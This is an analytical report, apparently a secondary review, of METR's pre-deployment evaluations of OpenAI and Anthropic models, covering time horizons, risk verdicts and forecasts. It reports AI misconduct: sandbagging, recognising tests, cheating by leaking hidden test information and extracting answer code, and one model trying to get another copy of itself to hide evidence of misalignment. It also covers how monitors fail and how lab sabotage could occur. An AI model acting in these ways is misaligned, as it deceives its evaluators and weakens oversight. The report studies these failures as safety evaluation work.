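Only the 31 RE-Bench transcripts came from the tasks used to measure the time horizon. With *n* = 31 and *c* = 0.79, the chance of finding no sandbagging falls to 5% when *s* is about 12%, so the model could have sandbagged in up to that share of such attempts without making METR's null result very surprising. That is more than three times the share of attempts that METR rescored for cheating, and that rescoring shifted the horizon considerably.

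The result makes very large, openly planned sandbagging unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against subtle sandbagging. Suppose the model's true horizon was four times METR's estimate. According to the fitted curve, the model would have had to fail deliberately in about a quarter of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. If its reasoning revealed this as plainly as in the artificial examples, the chance of METR finding nothing in 31 attempts would be less than 0.1%. If the sandbagging was subtle and METR could catch only a fifth of cases, the chance would be about 18%.

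METR points out that a model could sandbag by imitating a weaker model or refusing more often, and that neither would necessarily look suspicious in a single transcript. It advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging, even when they include reasoning. When the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, it was worse at detecting sandbagging but about as good at detecting reward hacking, probably because cheating usually shows in the agent's code.

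Some evidence suggests that reasoning traces would expose a complicated plan. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model had used it. OpenAI found that o3 could rarely follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, and its success rate approached 1% for longer traces. Giving up early, however, takes little planning, so the traces may not expose it. The argument also depends on training not having taught the model to conceal its reasoning. OpenAI said it had put no direct pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do this, but METR did not verify that claim.

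METR gave more weight to evidence from outside the transcripts. The model's results matched OpenAI's expectations, METR's own impressions and other benchmarks, including one that probably resembled the model's training tasks. To hide a large jump in ability, the model would have had to underperform consistently across all of these. METR also thought the model was too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage. It based this view largely on earlier models so that sandbagging by this one could not easily distort it. But METR called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be.

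### Models that recognise a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell when someone is testing it. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise METR's tasks. One transcript in MALT shows what such recognition can look like. The agent wrote code that simulated web search results, with a comment that a real implementation would do actual searches.

OpenAI published Apollo's findings on the same question for GPT-5. The model often reasoned about what a typical test looks like or what the grader wanted. It took covert or deceptive actions in about 4% of attempts, compared with 8% for o3. But it showed less awareness of being tested in the attempts where it acted covertly, which suggests it behaved better when it suspected a test. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 often acted deceptively even after considering that it might be in a test.

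This makes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's clean record in the three tempting scenarios less informative, since a model may refuse to blackmail anyone simply because it recognises a test. The effect on measured ability is less clear. A model that recognises a test may try harder because training rewards high scores, and the reward hacking fits that pattern. To sandbag, a model would need both to recognise the test and to have a reason to look weak.

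### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold (METR, 2026). In some cases, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

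The table compares the effect on the two models' 50% horizons. METR used its enlarged 2026 suite for GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing the rows is more informative than comparing the columns.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 2 h 45 min | 11.3 h (5–40 h) |
| Discard the attempt | No estimate given | 71 h (13–11,400 h) |
| Count as success | About 3 h 48 min | Over 270 h |

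The highest estimate is about 1.4 times the lowest for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 24 times the lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which is why the interval is so wide.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The two higher figures are far above 16 hours, the limit to which METR trusts the suite, and METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The time horizon played little part in this judgement, although it had been central to those in 2025.

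METR nevertheless found the open misconduct partly reassuring. OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and shared them, including cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

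METR had similarly argued about o3 that developers who penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR suggested using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then fixing them, instead of penalising the model.

Catching clumsy misconduct offers only limited reassurance, because it doesn't show what share of careful misconduct would go undetected. GPT-5.6 Sol also showed substantial awareness of its test environment. METR said that testing a model shortly before release cannot establish whether training is making models better behaved or just better at evading the monitors. Finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

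<!-- Editor's note: The brief's count of 6 of 24 for the kernel task is left out. The researcher's note asks for a check before use, and neither copy of METR's June 2025 post supplied here contains the per-task table. The reconciliation covers the other published rates. -->

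## From test scores to judgements about catastrophe

A time horizon describes the tasks a model can do, but showing whether the model could help cause a catastrophe requires a further argument about what a catastrophe would take. Through spring 2025, METR's verdicts mostly compared a model with people or with other models. In August 2025, in its assessment of GPT-5, METR began to argue that the risk was low and to list the assumptions behind that judgement.

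### How the verdicts changed

| Model | Verdict | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | METR "compared models' performance with that of humans given different time limits" | OpenAI, in the forum post *gpt 4o system card* |
| o1-preview | It "did not exceed the capabilities of the best existing public model" | METR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No "significant evidence for a level of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models" | METR |
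| o3 | METR "does not consider these results to indicate that o3 poses significant catastrophic risks" | OpenAI, summarising METR |
| GPT-5 | Further incremental development was "unlikely to pose risks through AI R&D automation or rogue replication" | METR, restating its finding in November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | If trends hold, "further development would pose low risk for these threat models" | METR |

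In its account of the GPT-4o test, OpenAI reports how the agent compared with people but makes no finding about danger, so readers have to decide for themselves whether that level of ability is worrying.

In its verdict on o1-preview, METR compared the model with another model and added that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. Without such a limit, nobody can argue that a model is safe because it is incapable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges the same problem with the company's own tests, describing them as "a lower bound for potential capabilities".

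Comparing a model with its predecessors can still be reassuring. If people have used one model for months without disaster, another with similar capabilities probably adds little danger. This reasoning applies to both DeepSeek models, but it leaves out cost. METR estimated that the open models were 5 to 28 times cheaper to run than the older models they matched. The lower price would make it easier for a model to survive if it had to earn money to pay for its own computing power.

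METR couldn't make this comparison for o3, which was more capable than every other public model. OpenAI says in its summary only that the results did not indicate a significant catastrophic risk, which is a weaker claim than saying they showed the risk was low. METR had tested o3 briefly and with simple scaffolds, so it might have missed signs of danger. TechCrunch quotes METR's warning that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI also accepts in its summary that outsiders who test a fully trained model can give only "limited safety assurances".

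In 2023, before any of the twelve reports, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their agents were "far from capable of ARA". This is METR's clearest statement that agents lacked this ability, and it is a stronger claim than any of the verdicts above on models before GPT-5.

### What failing an easy task proves

METR's R1 report sets out the reasoning behind the early verdicts. METR designed all its tasks to be easier than replicating, automating AI research or carrying out cybercrime autonomously. A model that fails the tasks therefore probably can't do those harder things either, but one that passes might still be far from dangerous.

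This reasoning works only if the tasks require skills that the dangerous activity also requires. METR included many generic tasks because it expected that a model's general ability to act autonomously would limit what it could do in cyberattacks or replication. This link could be weaker for a model with an unusual mix of skills. R1, for example, was bad at fixing its own code, but a model with that fault might still be good at finding weaknesses in other people's code.

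The model must also have performed as well as it could for its failures to show the limits of its abilities. METR did not check whether R1 could misrepresent its abilities, and it said its tests were not robust to a model deliberately underperforming.

METR also worried that its tasks were too artificial to capture what replication would require. Some, such as setting up a web server, were much tidier than the real work. This is mainly a problem when a model succeeds, since failing even the tidy version is stronger evidence that the model would fail the real one.

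The reasoning becomes less useful as models improve. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model able to replicate would pass the suite 95% of the time, and 40% of new models that can't replicate would also pass. To update the odds that a model can replicate, testers multiply them by the probability of its result if it can and divide by the probability of the same result if it can't:

- Failing reduces the odds to a twelfth of what they were (0.05 / 0.60).
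- Passing increases them about 2.4 times (0.95 / 0.40).

If 90% of the models that can't replicate also pass, failing only halves the odds that a model can replicate, because failures are now rare for any model and more likely to be flukes. Passing raises those odds by about 6%, so the suite is almost uninformative whatever the result.

The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, says that GPT-5 may have been close to the highest score METR's tasks could measure. METR had found at least seven tasks that the model never completed, and was confident that these failures were genuine. These are separate from the seven faulty tasks that METR excluded when it checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score. Seven tasks are about 4% of the suite, whereas in 2023 eight of the twelve tasks were never completed by any agent.

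The time horizon avoids part of this problem because it depends on how often an agent fails long tasks and doesn't require tasks that the agent never completes. But METR still had to explain why an agent that sometimes completed eight-hour tasks was far from dangerous.

### The argument for GPT-5

According to the GPT-5 system card, METR tentatively reached four conclusions:

1. GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold.
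2. It was unlikely to be able to significantly mislead researchers about its abilities through a deliberate strategy, or to sabotage further AI development.
3. It was unlikely to be capable of rogue replication.
4. These conclusions had some margin, and would probably still hold after some further incremental development.

METR needed a margin, a finding that also covered somewhat stronger models, because it had received GPT-5 so late. By then, OpenAI could already have been using the model internally, and thieves could have stolen its weights. If METR had found a serious danger, the best time for precautions would already have passed. The margin gives the developer some warning about the next model.

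METR's argument for GPT-5, which it reused for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has three premises: the threats require far more ability than current models have, the new model is an ordinary improvement on an established trend, and no other evidence gives serious reason to doubt the measurements. If all three are true, the model is very unlikely to be capable of either threat.

METR's argument is about what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can do. METR did not assess whether the model's goals matched those of its developer or users. It also left out misuse by people, persuasion, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR's verdict of low risk therefore doesn't mean the model was safe in general.

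### How much ability the threats require

METR treats AI research automation and rogue replication as precursors to an AI takeover, in which AI systems overpower the world's governments and might kill large numbers of people or everyone. It notes that people disagree widely about how likely a takeover is. METR looks for precursors because the abilities needed for a takeover seem far off. It thinks the overall risk is probably low if a model can neither automate AI research nor carry out rogue replication.

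METR would consider the research threshold crossed if AI made researchers more than ten times as fast as researchers with no AI help, or otherwise set off a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. METR argues that people would take more than a tenth as long to review, correct and understand an agent's code as they would have taken to write it, at least in some areas. If people still have to spend a share *r* of the original working time, the largest possible speedup is:

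1 / r

If people still have to spend 15% of the original time on the work, the speedup is at most 6.7 times, even if the agent writes its code instantly. A tenfold speedup would therefore require agents to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision, which METR thought unlikely because the agents were so unreliable.

This argument has a gap because the limit depends on the average checking time across all the work, and "at least in some areas" may cover only part of it. If checking takes 2% of the original time for half the work and 20% for the other half, the limit is about 9 times, just below the threshold. If the second figure is 15%, the limit is almost 12 times. A company in a hurry might also skip detailed checks, although mistakes in unchecked code would slow it down later.

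Other results also make a tenfold speedup from these models look unlikely. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 20 problems that had delayed its own research and engineering, each of which had taken a team more than a day to solve. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of the models it tested. If problems like these take up a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't help with them, the speedup can't exceed tenfold, even if all other work takes no time. However, OpenAI chose particularly difficult problems, so the result is weak evidence of how much GPT-5 speeds up routine work.

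METR's threshold for counting AI research as automated is also high. A model that made researchers five times as fast would be well below it, but would let them do a year's work in about ten weeks. That could make an assessment out of date long before any model reached the threshold.

METR gives no comparable number for rogue replication. It expects that a model would need to be much more reliable, on much more complex operations, because law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams would be trying to stop it. Reliability matters because failures accumulate. If an operation has ten steps and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each one, the whole operation succeeds about 11% of the time.

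But an agent with many chances doesn't need to be reliable. An operation with an 11% success rate has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts would probably not be independent, because copies of one model share its weaknesses and the first failures could alert the authorities. One success would also not be enough, because the agent would have to keep the resources it acquired. METR's emphasis on reliability is therefore reasonable, but it applies best to operations that have to keep working for a long time or where failures have serious consequences.

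METR also does not state the time horizon at which either threat would become possible. It says only that the horizon it projected for the next six months, below 20 hours, would still be too short. A critic could accept all of METR's measurements and still reject its verdict by arguing that the danger begins at a shorter horizon. METR had no experiment that could settle this disagreement, so it relied on the arguments about supervision and reliability and on its experience with earlier agents.

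### What an ordinary improvement implies

METR's experience with earlier agents was relevant to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only if the model was not very different from them. METR had found that agents improve somewhat smoothly. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max continued that trend, with no important change in its design or in what it could access, the observed behavior of earlier models was a useful guide to what it could do.

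In its GPT-5 assessment, METR had concluded that further "incremental development" was safe. It defined this term as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without changes in design or access that would affect the risk. GPT-5's time horizon was about 49% longer than o3's, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 18% longer than GPT-5's, so the latest improvement was well within the limit.

METR later acknowledged that this definition risked being circular. Testers had to measure how much better a new model was before they could tell whether the GPT-5 verdict covered it, but a forecast is most useful before anyone can measure the model. METR said it would define future forecasts by inputs such as time or computing power, and its November assessment covered six months of further development.

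The improvement could also be larger than METR reported. The upper end of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's confidence interval is about 2.2 times the estimate, a difference equal to nearly eight months of progress if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or about four and a half months if it doubles every four. The comparison with GPT-5 is more reliable than this interval suggests, because errors in the task set affect both models alike and other benchmarks gave similar results.

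A small improvement is reassuring only if the previous model was well short of the threshold, because small improvements add up. Six improvements as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5 would multiply the time horizon by about eleven, although each would count as incremental. METR therefore has to estimate again how far away the danger is for each new model, even if the model is on trend.

### What OpenAI's assurances support

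METR also asked OpenAI about things that external testing can't reveal. The table summarises the assurances METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and what would follow if each of METR's assumptions were false.

| METR's assumption | What OpenAI stated | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to mislead testers | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Low scores and clean reasoning traces could both be misleading |
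| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its measured abilities fitted the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR could not rely on its monitor's record with earlier models |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically | The model could be much more capable than METR measured |
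| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and people had some oversight of any security-critical work it did | The model could interfere with the evidence for its own safety |
| METR's assumptions about the next six months were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information | METR could be underestimating the models that would follow |

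For GPT-5, OpenAI published a similar list without the last two rows. METR said the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. According to the system card, METR was much more confident in its conclusions than in its earlier pre-release assessments. But METR assumed the answers were true and did not check them independently.

Even if every statement was true, some of the assumptions could be false. OpenAI might know of no contradictory evidence only because nobody had looked for it. The statement about hidden reasoning rules out only direct training pressure. If OpenAI rewarded answers that looked good, a model might still learn to make its reasoning look good too, and so conceal its actual reasoning.

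Some differences in wording also matter. In METR's November list, the assurance that reasoning traces are no harder to monitor than expected refers to GPT-5, although the report is about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR may have reused the earlier text. The statement about elicitation also changed. OpenAI said it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve GPT-5's performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it had shared any such technique with METR, which leaves open whether it had found one.

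Specific statements are still better than general trust. For example, if OpenAI had been using a much better scaffold internally, an employee could recognise that the published statement was false. The statements also show which facts the verdict depends on and which an independent inspector would need to check.

METR's own evidence partly supports the assurances. The GPT-5 system card reports that METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to review 789 runs, and the monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging. That is nearly ten times as many transcripts as METR checked for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But a larger sample doesn't help with sandbagging that the monitor can't recognise, and an o4-mini monitor had missed at least one blatant case of cheating in METR's labelled transcripts.

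METR's staff read some of GPT-5's reasoning themselves and found that the model sometimes detected that it was in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run, it correctly identified METR's "Fix Embedding" task. In others, it named the wrong test or organisation.

METR had not taken rigorous countermeasures, and it accepted that a sufficiently capable model could therefore have undermined the assessment. It thought GPT-5 could have faked the results undetected only if there had been an unlikely jump in the model's abilities, in what it could access, or in the gap between its written and real reasoning. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances to rule out such a jump. Because METR needed those assurances to interpret the transcripts, the transcripts and the assurances are not independent reasons for confidence.

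### The gap between benchmarks and real work

METR also argues that agents do worse in practice than their benchmark scores suggest, and it treats the scores as a rough upper limit on their real-world abilities. In METR's experience with agents, including GPT-5, those that could solve many hour-long programming tasks also made "catastrophic errors stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party".

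The vending machine is a useful example because running one means dealing with money, stock and customers. That is more like earning an income, one of the requirements for replication, than most software tasks are. But METR gives no error rates for either example, so the examples don't show how large the gap is or whether it is shrinking.

METR ran a randomised controlled trial of how AI tools from early 2025 affected the productivity of experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use the tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. Developers with AI therefore worked at about 84% of their normal speed, and AI would have to make them about twelve times faster than that to reach METR's research threshold.

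In November, METR described the result more cautiously, as little or no benefit. It pointed out that early-2025 models already had 50% time horizons of about an hour, so a reader who knew only the benchmark might have expected them to save a lot of time.

The developers' familiarity with their own projects may explain part of this contrast. If they had the same advantage over newcomers as the maintainers of METR's own software, a one-hour task on METR's scale would take the developers about 3 to 12 minutes. In that case, the trial doesn't show that the benchmark exaggerates what agents can do for newcomers.

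The trial also tested people using AI as a tool, whereas the threats METR assesses involve agents working with little or no supervision. METR described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared later that year, with a time horizon nearly three times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

In a follow-up that compared the two standards more directly, METR ran an agent on a small set of real tasks from the trial. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. Automatic scoring can therefore give an agent credit for work that a person would reject. This supports METR's argument about research automation, since people would have to spend time correcting such code before adding it to a shared project.

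Reviewers' rejection of an agent's code is weaker evidence about whether the agent could replicate. To set up copies of itself, an agent needs code that works, but the code doesn't have to be readable or well documented. Many of the faults that lead a reviewer to reject code might therefore not matter, although poor code might still break later and bring the operation down.

An agent in a real setting could also get help that METR's tests do not offer, by asking people or paying them, as GPT-4 did with the TaskRabbit worker. So benchmark scores are not a strict upper limit on what an agent can do. METR found that agents usually did worse in practice, which makes its verdict more plausible, but a rare exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

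### Why METR stopped assessing lab sabotage

METR's conclusions about GPT-5 covered sabotage of further AI development, known as lab sabotage, but its conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not. METR explained that deciding which kinds of sabotage to include had become increasingly hard. It also thought that a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer than it had.

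The difficulty is partly one of definition, because an agent could weaken a safety test, leave a security flaw in a program, or do slightly worse research than it is able to. Slightly worse research can look like an ordinary mistake. An outside tester would also need to know what work the developer gives its agents and how carefully people check it. By contrast, METR can use a virtual machine to test the skills needed for replication without knowing much about OpenAI's daily work.

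METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly covered sabotage. METR examined whether the model could have tampered with the evidence in the assessment, and asked OpenAI whether the model did critical safety or security work. But human oversight protects against sabotage only if the people overseeing the work would notice it, and OpenAI promised only "some human oversight" of security-critical work.

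The omission matters because sabotage may require less ability than either of METR's thresholds. An agent that already works inside a company may only have to introduce one flaw that nobody notices, without earning money, renting computers or evading the police. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found o3 able to sabotage AI research, for example by compromising other AI systems through hidden weaknesses. Apollo explicitly told o3 to do this, so the test measured ability, not inclination. Apollo thought o3 was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

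METR acknowledged that undetected sabotage at AI companies or other institutions could make a later takeover harder to prevent, even if the model never crossed either threshold. In November, it concluded that the overall risk of takeover from models OpenAI developed on trend over the next six months was "very low". METR based that conclusion on the two precursors alone, so low risk is better supported for those two routes than for takeover overall. METR returned to the danger from inside institutions in its 2026 study of internal models at four AI companies.

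## Projecting the judgement six months ahead

Both dangers METR tests for can arise inside an AI company before it releases a model, so a judgement that covers only the model being released may come too late. In 2025, METR therefore began to judge models that OpenAI had not yet built.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts powerful AI models with cars and toys, which companies test before selling because the main risk is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before its release. Thieves could steal its weights, or employees could misuse it in secret. The model itself might pursue a goal that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and this could happen even during training.

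Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop using it internally, but as long as it keeps the weights, someone can steal them. METR still considered tests before release necessary, but recommended adding earlier tests and forecasts of future models' capabilities, so that a company could avoid building a model that its safeguards can't handle.

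### From an amount of progress to a period of time

METR first attempted such a forecast in its August 2025 judgement on GPT-5, which also covered "incremental development", meaning improvements no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

Another step of that size would take the horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 24 minutes. METR considered two rates of progress. This step would take about four months if the horizon doubled every seven months, and a little over two if it doubled every four. The August verdict therefore gave only a short warning, how short depending on OpenAI's rate of progress.

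METR itself criticised the definition as circular. It would have covered a successor with a three-hour horizon but not one with a five-hour horizon, so someone would have had to measure the successor to know whether the definition covered it.

In November, METR instead defined its forecast by time, judging what OpenAI might develop over the next six months. This version is more informative because it can turn out to be wrong. But it is still somewhat circular, because METR assumed that there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. If a model exceeded the forecast, METR could say that the trend had broken. A fair test would require evidence of either change besides the model's high score.

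### How METR reached 13 hours

METR wanted a pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models, and calculated it in three steps:

1. It redrew its test data at random many times. Each redrawn set gave an estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon and an estimate of how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown.
2. In each set, it treated the model's horizon as if OpenAI had reached it 60 days before the release, then extended it into the future at that set's growth rate.
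3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, a value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

The second step allows for unreleased models. If OpenAI had been using a model as capable as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max since September, its best internal model by November could have been stronger than the one METR tested. Adding those two months of progress raises the projected horizon by about 22% if horizons double every seven months, and by about 41% if they double every four.

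The result was a 50% time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured 2 hours 42 minutes. This projection is pessimistic compared with METR's doubling times. Over the 222 days from the shifted starting date to the end of April, the seven-month doubling time would raise the measured horizon to about 5 hours 30 minutes, and the four-month doubling time to about 9 hours 30 minutes. Reaching METR's figure would require a doubling roughly every three months from the measured horizon, or every six months from the top of the model's confidence interval.

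METR thought that most reasonable extrapolations of the trend would give a horizon below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its conservative limit. Given the difference between 13 and 20 hours and a four-month doubling time, OpenAI's internal models could have been about 70 days further ahead than METR assumed without passing the limit.

METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information and said this supported the 20-hour limit. Readers can't tell from this whether the real lead was longer or shorter than 60 days.

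The 97.5th percentile, 13 hours 25 minutes, reflects uncertainty about the measurements and the past growth rate, and it assumes that the trend continues. METR did not estimate the chance that the trend would not continue, so the percentile does not mean that METR gave OpenAI a 97.5% chance of staying below that figure.

### How large a break the limit could absorb

METR acknowledged that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months, although the trend rested on several years of data. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon fell between the values projected from seven-month and four-month doubling times, and within both 95% intervals, so it did little to show which rate would hold.

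The trend had probably changed before. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. It links a similar change in its own index of AI capabilities to the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Researchers needed time to recognise the change, and in March 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024".

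A similar change in November 2025 would not have invalidated the forecast. If growth had sped up by 40%, a seven-month doubling time would have fallen to five months, and the horizon at the end of April would have been about 7 hours 30 minutes, well below METR's projection. But if a new training method had suddenly doubled the horizon, on top of growth at the four-month rate, the result would have been about 19 hours. That is still within the 20-hour limit, but a second such jump would have exceeded it.

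The limit also depends on the task suite. On the enlarged suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, the horizons of the leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on the original suite. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon on the enlarged suite was about four hours. With an 89-day doubling time and the same 60-day shift, it would pass 22 hours by the end of April, even without taking a high percentile. The 89-day rate covers all developers rather than only OpenAI, and it is probably a little too fast because METR had not yet corrected its curve fitting. Even so, the limit looks much less conservative on the enlarged suite than on the original.

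### What a model with a 20-hour horizon could do

A model just below the limit would still fail more than half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer over 20 hours. METR gave five examples:

- Rebuild a Flash video game by playing it, without the original program.
- Run a language model on several machines so that it keeps working when hardware fails.
- Write an efficient program that plays perfect "ultimate tic-tac-toe", a more complicated version of the game.
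- Make a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze.
- Write a text-based adventure game to a given specification.

The first two tasks existed only as ideas, and METR had partly built the last three. It had very few tasks of this length, so it had little direct evidence about how agents handle them.

METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon reached the 20-hour limit, the 80% horizon would be about five hours, so the agent would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR's examples of such tasks were building an expert player for a new board game, repairing a small language model with scrambled internal representations, and constructing images that fool an image classifier.

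An agent that fails more than half the time can still cause harm. Assuming METR's ratio between the two horizons, an agent with the projected horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes would complete about 40% of 20-hour tasks. A company that could pay for several attempts and recognise a good result would get a lot of useful work from it.

METR's judgement that such an agent falls short of both dangers therefore depends on its arguments about supervision and reliability, and on its view that agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. METR concluded that the research danger was unlikely within six months and that rogue replication was very unlikely.

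### OpenAI's models in spring 2026

The projection can now be compared with later measurements. METR publishes its time-horizon estimates on an interactive web chart. The table takes the horizons from secondary listings of those estimates and the dates from METR's update log. All the horizons come from the enlarged suite.

| OpenAI model | Added to METR's page | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
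| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 February 2026 | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 April 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| GPT-5.5 | No estimate | – | – |

All the measured horizons are less than half of the projected 13 hours 25 minutes. A fair comparison favours METR even more, because METR made the projection on the original suite, and the enlarged suite gives strong models longer horizons. The change of suite raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If the projection rose by between 11% and 55%, it would be about 15 to 21 hours on the enlarged suite.

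The February estimates may also be too high. The listings repeat METR's January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex may predate the March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower GPT-5.2's horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

METR had meant the projection as an upper limit, so staying below it is a weak test of the trend. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, about four months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a 44% longer horizon. Over that period, the horizon would grow 49% if it doubled every seven months and 100% if it doubled every four. OpenAI's progress therefore looks closer to the slower trend. But if the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max predates the correction and the one for GPT-5.4 doesn't, real growth was faster than this comparison suggests.

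Reliability improved even less than METR had allowed for. In the three 2026 measurements after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% horizon was six to eight times as long as the 80% horizon. METR had assumed a ratio of about four. All three 80% horizons were under one hour. Errors in the human times tend to make 80% horizons too short, but probably not by enough to bring these models' 80% horizons near five hours. These results support the part of METR's argument that relies on agents being unreliable.

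The comparison has two gaps. The first is recent models without a time horizon. METR lists GPT-5.5 among these and warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. The second is unreleased models, which the projection was supposed to cover. If internal models are 60 days ahead of public ones, as METR assumes, a model released in late June best represents OpenAI's internal ability in late April.

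That model is GPT-5.6 Sol. Using its standard scoring, METR estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours, which is below the projection on either suite. But METR did not consider the estimate robust because the model cheated so often. The estimate therefore can't confirm that OpenAI's internal models stayed below the limit in April.

METR still concluded, from other evidence, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This standard differs slightly from November's, which was a tenfold speedup. METR had argued that such a speedup would require something close to full automation, so a model could in principle pass the November threshold without fully automating research.

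### Anthropic's stronger models

The projection covered only OpenAI, but the dangers don't depend on which company builds the model. In early 2026, Anthropic's models had the longest measured horizons. After the March correction, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. It estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the most its task suite can reliably measure.

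The estimate for Opus 4.6 depends unusually heavily on a few tasks. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR thought the model was probably just good at tasks where the goal is to improve a measurable result.

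The Mythos estimate is harder to compare with the projection, because it is a lower bound of 16 hours and the projection converts to a range of 15 to 21 hours on the enlarged suite. The same forecast for the whole industry might therefore have failed, although METR would have had to start it from the best model of any company, which would have raised the limit.

Some of METR's examples soon became outdated for these models. METR expected OpenAI's agents to remain unreliable on day-long tasks such as repairing a language model with scrambled representations. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at METR's version of this task in half of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in all of its attempts. Results on one task are weak evidence about day-long work in general, but they show how unevenly agents can improve.

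MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, is a similar case. It asks agents to recreate complex programs in a different programming language when they can use the original but can't see its source code. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR says that current agents can complete such tasks even when they would take people weeks. The report doesn't give a success rate, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the prediction of less than 50% on 20-hour tasks. But it suggests that human working time is a poor guide to difficulty when an agent can easily check its own progress.

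It matters more whether agents with horizons this long pose either of the two dangers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers better evidence on this than a projection, because METR examined agents in use inside four AI companies. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, within the six months that the November forecast covered.

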